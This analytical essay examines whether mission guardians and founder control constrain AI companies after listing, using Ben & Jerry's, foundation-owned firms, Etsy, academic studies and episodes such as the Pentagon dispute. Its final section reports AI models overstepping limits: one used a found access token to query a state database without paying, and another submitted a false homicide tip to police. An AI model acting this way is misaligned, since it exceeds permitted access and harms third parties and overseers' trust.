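The former directors challenged their removal, but on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf. He found that the contract sets out the board's powers "exhaustively" and that the right to sue is not among them (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims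 against Unilever*, 2026).

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf. But the contract gave them a duty to protect the mission but no right to enforce it in the company's name. OpenAI's guardians are better placed because two state attorneys general can go to court over the Foundation's mission.

Magnum also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). She has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they tried to discredit her because she supported Palestinian rights. In October 2026 the founders were trying to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum, whose quarterly revenue had just risen by more than 12% (Neerman, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, 2026).

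### What the dispute cost Unilever

After the July 2021 announcement, Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6%, cutting nearly $10 billion from its market value of about $150 billion. The loss was far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Fried and Reiter mention the fall in their account of the harm to investors, but they also note that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The news story they cite for the fall attributes it in the headline to rising commodity prices.

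Larger figures have the same problem. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, and that its shares had fallen by more than a fifth after six months. Those six months include January 2022, when investors reacted badly to news of Unilever's £50 billion bid for the drug company GSK's consumer-health business. The failed bid and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, also help explain why the chief executive, Alan Jope, later announced his retirement. Peltz advised Jope to end the boycott, so the dispute may have played some part.

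The costs that can be traced to the dispute are much smaller. The settlement with the directors committed Unilever to at least

2 × $2.5 million + 10 × $2 million = $25 million

or less than 0.02% of its value. Gioino puts the states' divestments at almost $1 billion, about 0.7% of Unilever's value, but a pension fund that sells existing shares takes no money from the company. Unilever also paid for lawyers and lost some customers and a good deal of its managers' time.

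A better test would compare Unilever's share price with those of similar companies between the announcement on 19 July and the results three days later. Neither Fried and Reiter nor Gioino reports such a comparison. The guardians clearly hurt Unilever, but the evidence does not show that they cost it billions.

### Too little or too much

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little. Guardians face pressure from a company that needs investors' money, founders who want it to grow, and many employees who own shares. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, calls such employees "superstakeholders" and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Nobody pays guardians more for resisting this pressure, and few outsiders would notice if they gave in.

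Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. An ordinary director who destroys a company's value can expect shareholders to vote for someone else. Guardians answer only to one another, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to measure their success or reward it. Nobody can easily stop guardians who pursue a personal cause or misjudge what they can achieve.

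Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also defeat their own aim. They count two cases among the three companies they studied. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' attempt to end sales in the occupied territories left Zinger with a permanent right to sell there. At OpenAI, the directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Anthropic, the third company, has had no such crisis.

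Anthropic's trust-termination vote, which lets a supermajority of shareholders end the Trust, may discourage trustees from making extreme decisions, because they know investors can dismiss them. But the same threat makes them weaker guardians. Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model that would earn investors $20 billion. If they expect investors to end the Trust over it, they may settle for a short delay or not raise the matter. Investors would then keep their earnings, but if the trustees were right about the danger, the public would lose its protection.

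Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity really is at risk, partly because investors would fear public anger or government action. That seems optimistic, because investors are most likely to want the guardians removed when people disagree about whether the danger is real, and the company's managers may be telling investors that it isn't.

A termination vote also works only if ownership is spread out. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so with such a vote it could have met any threshold and dismissed the guardians the first time they disagreed with it. At Anthropic, much now depends on how the founders vote.

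### How much three cases can show

Two failures out of three sounds like a high rate, but three is a very small number. Suppose only one in five companies with such guardians would ever have a meltdown. The chance of seeing two or more among three companies would still be

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a guardian arrangement might work indefinitely. The count also depends on disputed interpretations, including whether Altman's firing had anything to do with safety.

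It is also debatable whether the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling in the settlements under a renewed licence, and Ben & Jerry's would have kept profiting. The directors failed by their own standard when they made the sales harder to stop. But they also got something they wanted, because after the transfer the company said it would no longer profit from sales in Israel, and the later legal settlement promised money to Palestinian farmers.

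They may have cared more about taking a stand than about where the ice cream was sold, as Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote. Cohen seems to see taking a stand as the mission. He told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the fight was about whether the company would keep taking positions "that not everybody agrees with".

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which they describe as limited to matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to certain ingredients. The mission text that van den Hoek reprints is broader, committing the company to eliminating injustice in "international communities" and to supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. But it also describes the mission as nonpartisan, which supports Fried and Reiter's argument, so reasonable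 directors could have read the text either way.

Fried discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper describes. He does not name the dispute or the side that called him. His role is a reason to check the contested parts against other accounts, especially as several of the paper's details come from Unilever's court filings, though it does not make his argument wrong.

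The case also supports the opposite criticism, that guardians are too weak. Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "fully insulated" because the contract gave Unilever no way to dismiss them. But the company's owner controlled nearly everything the directors needed to use their power. Unilever gave away the Israeli business over their objections and cut off their charity's funding, and Magnum then changed the rules on who could serve.

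Fried and Reiter respond that the removals may prove unlawful, and that the directors did considerable damage during the more than four years when everyone treated them as unaccountable. This is a fair response about the harm to investors, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped the board would protect the mission.

van den Hoek, writing in spring 2025, reached a more favourable view. She found that the directors' control of board seats had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission much better than Unilever's contractual promises. The events of the following winter weaken that conclusion, although 25 years is still a long life for a promise made in a takeover.

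### Companies that foundations control

Many successful companies are controlled by a foundation or trust whose board often chooses its own members. Fried and Reiter argue that these companies are weak evidence that guardians and investors can coexist, because most of the foundations want much the same thing as investors.

| Company | What its controlling body is for | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|
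| Hershey | Paying for a school and its pupils | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | Giving the company a stable base, and funding research and good causes | Yes |
| Bosch | Running the business, while a separate foundation uses the dividends for public welfare | Almost none |
| Patagonia | Protecting the company's environmental purpose | None |
| OpenAI | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Yes |

The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate company, and uses its income to run a school for disadvantaged children. If Hershey earns an extra $100 million, the school benefits, and so do the other shareholders. A trustee who backed directors willing to sacrifice profits for another cause would breach a duty to the pupils.

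The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a broader purpose, but its grants for medical research also depend on dividends from the drug company. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation used its control for commercial reasons, as any investor with enough votes might have done. It wanted faster change on the company's board than the directors would accept, and the chair and six other independent directors left.

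The OpenAI Foundation also gains when its company does well, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the foundation's mission can require it to block a profitable product, while a school funded by Hershey's dividends has no comparable reason to stop the company from selling chocolate.

Even so, Hershey has had a serious conflict between investors and other interests. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake so that the school would not depend so heavily on one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the town of Hershey, and the trustees gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after allowing for wider market movements, the shares rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They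 estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

OpenAI's investors should probably pay more attention to that case than Fried and Reiter's comparison suggests. The trustees' aim was compatible with making money, but a state official could still put a town's interests ahead of the school's finances and the other shareholders.

### What studies of foundation-owned companies find

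Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

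Supporters of foundation ownership often cite Danish figures suggesting that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. That gap probably overstates how much foundation ownership helps. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so companies that fail young rarely become foundation-owned. Low debt also helps a company survive, and a cautious family could keep debt low without a foundation.

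Christa Børsting and Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that Danish foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer. This is some evidence that owners without a personal stake treat people well. But good pay can also make a company more productive, so the result does not show that these owners would give up large profits to protect strangers.

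These studies still weaken one part of the case against guardians, because they suggest that a lack of accountability alone does not cause meltdowns. Many Danish foundation boards also choose their own members and answer to no shareholders, yet their companies have not generally had meltdowns. Fried and Reiter's explanation is consistent with this if meltdowns come from combining unaccountable guardians with an aim that is hard to measure and often conflicts with profit.

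How separate the foundation's board is from the company's may also matter. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies performed better financially when their leaders were more separate from the foundation's. The study could not establish that separation caused the better results, and it did not measure fidelity to a mission. But a separate foundation board can judge the company's managers without judging itself, which is harder at OpenAI, where most directors sit on both boards.

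## Pressure from investors, staff and rivals after a listing

After a listing, investors, employees and rivals can weaken a company's public-benefit commitments even if they have no votes. Investors can refuse to buy new shares, employees can leave, and rivals can take business the company turns down. A protection that works against one of these groups may not work against another. For example, Anthropic's founders can outvote an activist investor, but that voting power doesn't stop an engineer from taking a job at OpenAI.

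### Amoral drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. In their explanation, a takeover bidder offers shareholders more than the market price because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. Shareholders who dislike the harm may still sell, because each knows that her own shares are very unlikely to decide whether the bid succeeds.

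Suppose a woman owns 100 shares and the bidder offers $10 a share above the market price. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of determining whether the bid succeeds, keeping them is worth five cents to her on average, while selling them earns her an extra $1,000. If most shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them would prefer it to fail.

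Directors who want to keep their jobs expect a takeover bid, so they make the profitable changes a bidder would make before one appears. Hart and Zingales thought companies would drift towards profit even without a bidder, because many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. They suggested that a founder could protect a commitment with a charter clause, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's, and Anthropic has a version of all three.

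The *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that AI companies have defended themselves mainly against shareholders, when the greater threat comes from essential employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company. OpenAI's board had no shareholders to answer to in 2023, but the staff and Microsoft still got Altman reinstated. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power as well as money, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

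The note acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative. The staff may have followed Altman out of loyalty, not for money. One disputed episode is weak evidence for the note's conclusion that drift may be inevitable.

Tallarita, who co-wrote the studies of the Business Roundtable's signatories, had already applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which puts more weight on money. He argues that AI developers need so much of it that even creative governance will struggle to contain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda (2023), he thinks a company that is serious about its social purpose must constrain "both investors and executives". Anthropic has limited its investors' power far more than its executives', since the founders run the company and also control the Class F share. Tallarita expects that governments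 will have to step in to deal with catastrophic risks, as they do with nuclear and biological hazards.

### Which protections work against which pressure

| Source of pressure | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A low share price or a need for new capital | Cash reserves, and a board that can tolerate a low price | Voting control, because nobody has to buy new shares |
| Activist investors | The founders' votes at Anthropic, and the Foundation's right to appoint directors at OpenAI | PBC status alone |
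| Takeover bids | The same voting rights, and a PBC board's freedom to refuse | A safety policy that the new owner could rewrite |
| Staff paid in shares | Cash pay, and share awards that depend on safety | Voting control, trustees and charter clauses |
| Suppliers that own shares | Long contracts with several suppliers | Taking away the suppliers' votes |
| Rivals | Laws or agreements that bind the whole industry | Anything in one company's charter |

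### The share price and new capital

When investors trade existing shares, the company neither gains nor loses money. The price matters to the company when it next sells shares or uses them to buy another business or pay staff. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares at $83 each, or 1.2 billion at half that price.

It has little need to do so soon. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and the IPO and the private sale brought in nearly $120 billion more. On third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, its adjusted operating margin of 11% implies costs of about $15 billion. At that rate its cash would last

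$250 billion ÷ $15 billion ≈ 17 quarters

or about four years, even with no revenue at all. A company with this much money needs investors' approval far less than Tallarita's argument assumes.

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. If the payments fell evenly over ten years, they would come to $80 billion a year, while its revenue is running at about $67 billion a year. Its revenue has to keep growing to cover the payments. These contracts would make a long pause in releases expensive whatever shareholders think, and the founders can't use their votes to cancel them.

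Investors also expect growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. On the first day of trading, the five analysts who recommended buying the shares had an average price target of about $116, or 40% above the IPO price, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). The founders can ignore such forecasts without losing their jobs, but many employees have savings that depend on the share price.

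### Activists and bidders

An activist investor buys a small stake and campaigns for changes such as cost cuts, new directors or a sale of the company. To win a vote, it needs support from other shareholders, especially the large funds. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that those funds press managers to deliver returns immediately or face replacement. This pressure may hurt the people whose savings the funds invest, because those people are also workers, taxpayers and neighbours of the companies.

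At Anthropic, a fund with 2% of the Class A shares would have about 1% of general votes, and it would lose to the founders even if every other outside shareholder backed it. At OpenAI, no number of ordinary shares would let the fund choose a director. PBC status alone gives much weaker protection against investor pressure, because shareholders can replace the directors.

A hostile bidder would face the same voting rights. However, a larger company can get much of what it wants without buying shares, by hiring the staff and licensing the technology. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up that was itself a PBC, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Anthropic is far too big to absorb this way all at once, but a rival could hire one research team at a time, and the Trust can't stop engineers from resigning.

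### Staff paid in shares

*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) points out that owners control a company only in a legal sense, because a company consists of people, and it is hard to make people do what they don't want to do. Paying employees in shares changes what they want. If an engineer owns 50,000 shares and a delayed model lowers the share price by $10, the delay costs her $500,000.

A listing could weaken or strengthen this pressure. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reports, and they can sell more as the lock-up ends. An engineer who has moved her money into other investments has less to lose from a delay, so she may find it easier to support one. She can also afford to quit. In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie used US census data to show that IPOs led more employees to leave for start-ups but not for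 established companies. They suggested that new wealth had made people more willing to take the risk.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 staff and has at times struggled to keep its original culture. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety in September, and on the day of the listing he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters.

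Nolan's account of the culture rests on five people, and rapid hiring would probably have changed the company even without an IPO. Still, the Class E shares give employees a vote on changes to Anthropic's structure. If the most worried employees leave and their replacements care more about the share price, that vote becomes a weaker protection, even if nobody amends the charter.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares after three years if their company has met safety goals, and fewer if it has not. But someone has to measure safety, and companies that link executives' pay to social and environmental targets tend to set targets that the executives nearly always meet. The note suggests having an outside body like Anthropic's Trust judge whether the goals were met. Even a good judge couldn't reduce these awards for a danger that appears ten years later.

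The other remedy is to pay staff in cash raised by selling special debt. One proposed bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals, and another would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission. According to the note, such debt would probably not attract enough investors. Anthropic could now simply pay more of its wages in cash, though it would have to compete for staff with rivals that offer shares.

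### Rivals and customers

Founders and trustees have no power over a competitor that accepts work their company has refused. Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because companies without guardians will rush to take the profitable work they turn down. Suppose Anthropic refuses a $2 billion contract for a dangerous hacking tool. If a rival delivers an equally good tool a month later, the refusal delays the danger by a month and the rival has $2 billion more to spend on its next model. The refusal does much more good if no rival can build a comparable tool for two years.

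Strine compares competition without strict rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players start fouling to survive. He wants governments to enforce the rules, including initially strict liability for companies whose AI causes harm.

Anthropic hopes competition can also favour safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a careful company can succeed commercially. This is most plausible where an unsafe model would harm the customer. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it gains much less from tests that stop terrorists from using the same model, since most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

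Public scrutiny also counters pressure from investors. Christine Beckman, a management professor, said of Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, that a company with a social certificate exposes itself to accusations of hypocrisy and a wider range of criticism, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016). A campaign group, Americans for Tax Fairness, had asked B Lab to deny Etsy its certificate because the company had set up an Irish subsidiary that lowered its taxes and reduced some of its financial reporting.

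Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker in a comment about OpenAI that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. OpenAI will have to publish more once it lists. But scrutiny can also discourage companies from making promises that could expose them to accusations of hypocrisy.

### Etsy

Etsy, which B Lab had certified since 2012, went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. The price soon reached about $30, then fell to $6.04 the following February (Elvidge). Etsy's revenue growth slowed from 44% at the beginning of 2015 to 25% at the end of 2016 (Technical.ly, 2017).

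In May 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly urged the company to consider a sale. It complained of slower sales growth and rising costs. Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017) reports that the shares were trading at about $11, and that the fund thought they were worth $15.50 in an immediate sale and up to $30 if Etsy improved its operations.

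Two other investment firms, TPG and Dragoneer, revealed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% the same month and also pressed for changes. Together the three owned about 10% of Etsy, which had no controlling shareholder to protect its managers. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman. Over the year Etsy cut 230 jobs, or 22% of its workforce, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018).

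That November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its B Corp certification. B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become public benefit corporations, and Etsy had until December to convert. Silverman called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies" in the announcement, which appears in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*.

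The activists may not have caused this decision. The law firm Hanson Bridgett pointed out before the IPO that the certificate would lapse in 2017 unless the board and shareholders voted to convert (*Etsy's IPO*, 2015). In 2017 Delaware still required two thirds of all outstanding votes for a conversion. If holders of 80% of the votes had taken part and the three funds had opposed the change, about 95% of the other votes cast would have had to favour it. But Etsy never asked its shareholders to vote on converting. Veeva later showed that a listed company could convert, though under a simple-majority rule.

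Quartz blamed Etsy's troubles on the company's own mistakes rather than its social commitments. Slow growth and rising costs would have attracted activist investors to almost any company without a controlling shareholder. Etsy's most avoidable mistake with the certificate was probably not converting to a PBC before it listed, when it had far fewer shareholders to persuade. Anthropic and OpenAI both became PBCs while private.

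Investors did very well under the new management, and the shares passed $200 in 2021. Etsy's sellers, whose interests the company had said were intertwined with its own, did less well. Etsy raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022, when thousands of sellers closed their shops for a week in protest. A PBC's board could legally have made the same decisions, so becoming a PBC might have saved the certificate without changing much for the sellers.

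### What happens to companies after they list

Companies often go public when their prospects are about to change, so simply comparing their conduct before and after an IPO can mislead. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) deals with this by comparing innovative companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. His sample covers roughly 1,800 US filings between 1985 and 2003.

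The companies that withdrew might also have been weaker, so Bernstein estimated the effect of going public from differences caused by movements in the Nasdaq index. A company is more likely to withdraw if the index falls in the two months after it files, but the fall has little to do with the quality of the company's future research.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies continued to innovate, partly by hiring new inventors and buying more technology from outside.

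The decline was smaller in companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to dismiss. This suggests that founder control could protect long-term research at Anthropic, perhaps including safety research. But patent citations are a poor measure of safety, and Bernstein's results apply most directly to companies that would have withdrawn their listings after a moderate fall in the market. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, so it was probably not one of them.

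In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied harm to outsiders more directly, using data on US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After allowing for differences in industry, location and other company characteristics, they found that independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies backed by investment firms did no better than public ones.

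The study shows only a correlation, because companies weren't assigned to public or private ownership at random. Its result for investor-backed companies is the most relevant to Anthropic, which had taken billions of dollars from profit-seeking investors long before it listed. If such investors matter more than the listing, much of the pressure existed before Anthropic went public. Shive and Forster also found lower emissions at public companies with more mutual fund ownership, which fits poorly with Strine's view that large funds push companies towards harm.

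Newer research offers indirect evidence from companies that left the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), by Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw, found a large and lasting fall in workplace injuries after private equity firms bought listed US companies. Less pressure for quick profits may explain this, though new owners also change managers and working methods.

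Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu show in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025) how a company can satisfy its critics without reducing harm. Companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure, often ones they already did business with. The sellers' ESG ratings improved, but pollution did not fall. An AI company could similarly license a risky product to a less prominent partner, so outsiders would need to track the product as well as the company.

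None of these studies covers a company whose founders can outvote all its other shareholders while a trust elects most of the board. Dammann's finding that listed PBCs had no better ESG scores doesn't show how such a company would behave, because it rests on nine much smaller companies. The studies are most useful for understanding pressures that Anthropic's voting rules don't address. The inventors Bernstein studied and the employees Babina studied could leave regardless of who controlled the board, and so can Anthropic's researchers.

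## Cases in which keeping a promise was costly

The best evidence of whether promises constrain Anthropic and OpenAI comes from occasions when keeping one required a sacrifice, or would have. Eight such episodes between 2023 and 2026 are public in enough detail to examine.

### How to judge a case

The same five steps work for each episode:

1. Find the promise as the company wrote it before the conflict began.
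2. Estimate what keeping it would cost, from what the company knew at the time.
3. Record what the company did.
4. Ask what it would have done without the promise.
5. Identify the person, contract, law or share right that made it comply, if any did.

The earlier wording of the promise matters because a company can easily call a choice principled after making it. The cost estimate should be based on what managers knew at the time, because a threat that never materialized may still have frightened them.

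To work out what a company would have done without its promise, it helps to know how a similar company that made no such promise behaved, and whether managers cited the promise while deciding or only afterwards.

Public cases are not a fair sample. Companies publicise their sacrifices, while a promise that managers quietly dropped may never reach a newspaper.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

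Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion.

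In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept it. Anthropic refused two days later, with Amodei saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree (Tom's Hardware).

The contract itself was fairly small. Working back from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and its growth rates, its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about

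$16.8 billion ÷ 1.45 ÷ 2.44 ≈ $4.7 billion

so the whole contract was worth about 4% of one quarter's revenue.

Anthropic had much more to lose from the Pentagon's threat to label it a "supply chain risk". On 27 February, Anthropic said Hegseth had implied that companies doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell to the military. Anthropic argued that the law gave Hegseth no such authority, but it could not be sure the courts would agree. It still said no punishment would change its position.

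Donald Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute, but the company kept both bans.

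Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

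The appeals court majority read the second law as covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public support of AI regulation.

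The Pentagon had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the complaint was based on a misunderstanding. But a company can hardly learn whether a customer respects its limits without asking questions, and if those questions count as evidence of a security risk, checking on customers also puts the company at risk.

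The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any company that replaces Anthropic must now accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the next company to keep a promise like this will know beforehand that it risks the label.

Anthropic clearly gave up money and political favour here, but it is much less clear that any formal commitment made it do so. The bans were contract terms that management had written and could have agreed to drop. If the directors had studied the Pentagon's demand and accepted it, the safe harbour would very probably have protected them. No public evidence shows that the Trust took part.

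The founders' convictions explain the refusal better. Amodei gave moral and technical reasons, including that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable, so its objection was not permanent. Many employees would probably have been angry if it had given in, and some customers may have liked the refusal.

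### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and later described the deal as confusing, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI's usage policy once banned all "military and warfare" uses, but the company deleted those words in January 2024, so no blanket ban applied when it made the deal in 2026.

In 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, a term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.

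A limit that depends on the law can weaken when the law changes. If Congress allowed the military to buy and analyse Americans' location records, a promise to follow the law would not forbid that use, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance still could.

OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the same customer in the same week. Both were public benefit corporations, and a charity controlled OpenAI, yet OpenAI accepted the wording and Anthropic did not. This suggests the people in charge mattered more than the legal form, though the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI believed it had secured similar protections by other means.

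The deal also limited what Anthropic's refusal achieved, because the Pentagon quickly replaced the supplier it had lost, as one would expect from Fried and Reiter's argument about rivals.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix security flaws. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic initially considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding such flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class available to everyone, and gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners.

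Although Anthropic's promise in February to delay highly capable models when it had a clear lead might have applied to Mythos Preview, the company stated in the technical report published with the model that its policy had not required the restriction. By its own account, it held the model back voluntarily.

The cost of the restriction is uncertain. Anthropic's growth figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If an immediate general release would have raised that by 10%, the restriction cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. The figure could be far lower, because a large model needs a lot of computing power and Anthropic may not have had enough to serve everyone.

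Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution. If criminals had used the model in a serious attack, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation a few months before its IPO. The restricted release also advertised how powerful the model was.

This is the most interesting case for assessing the Trust because the trustees reportedly influenced the release. If managers had planned a wide release and the trustees talked them out of it, the Trust would have constrained the company without removing any directors. But the managers may already have favoured caution and consulted trustees who agreed with them. The public reports don't show which happened, though messages or minutes from before the decision could.

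### Anthropic's disclosure of unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, 17 days before it published its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases involving federal, state and local government sites. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

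The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a form claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

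The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
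| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic's report dates the notification a day later, to 8 October. Either way, Anthropic took far longer to notice the tip than to decide whether to report it. A promise to be open would not have helped during those 72 days, because the company did not know it had anything to disclose.

Anthropic had promised regular Risk Reports and says it wants to publish more reports between them. But its safety policy set no deadline for telling people affected by an incident, so being slow to tell them did not clearly break a promise.

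Disclosure had drawbacks for Anthropic, which turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Bad publicity just before an IPO can also be expensive. If it had lowered the offering price by 1%, the IPO would have raised about $0.8 billion less.

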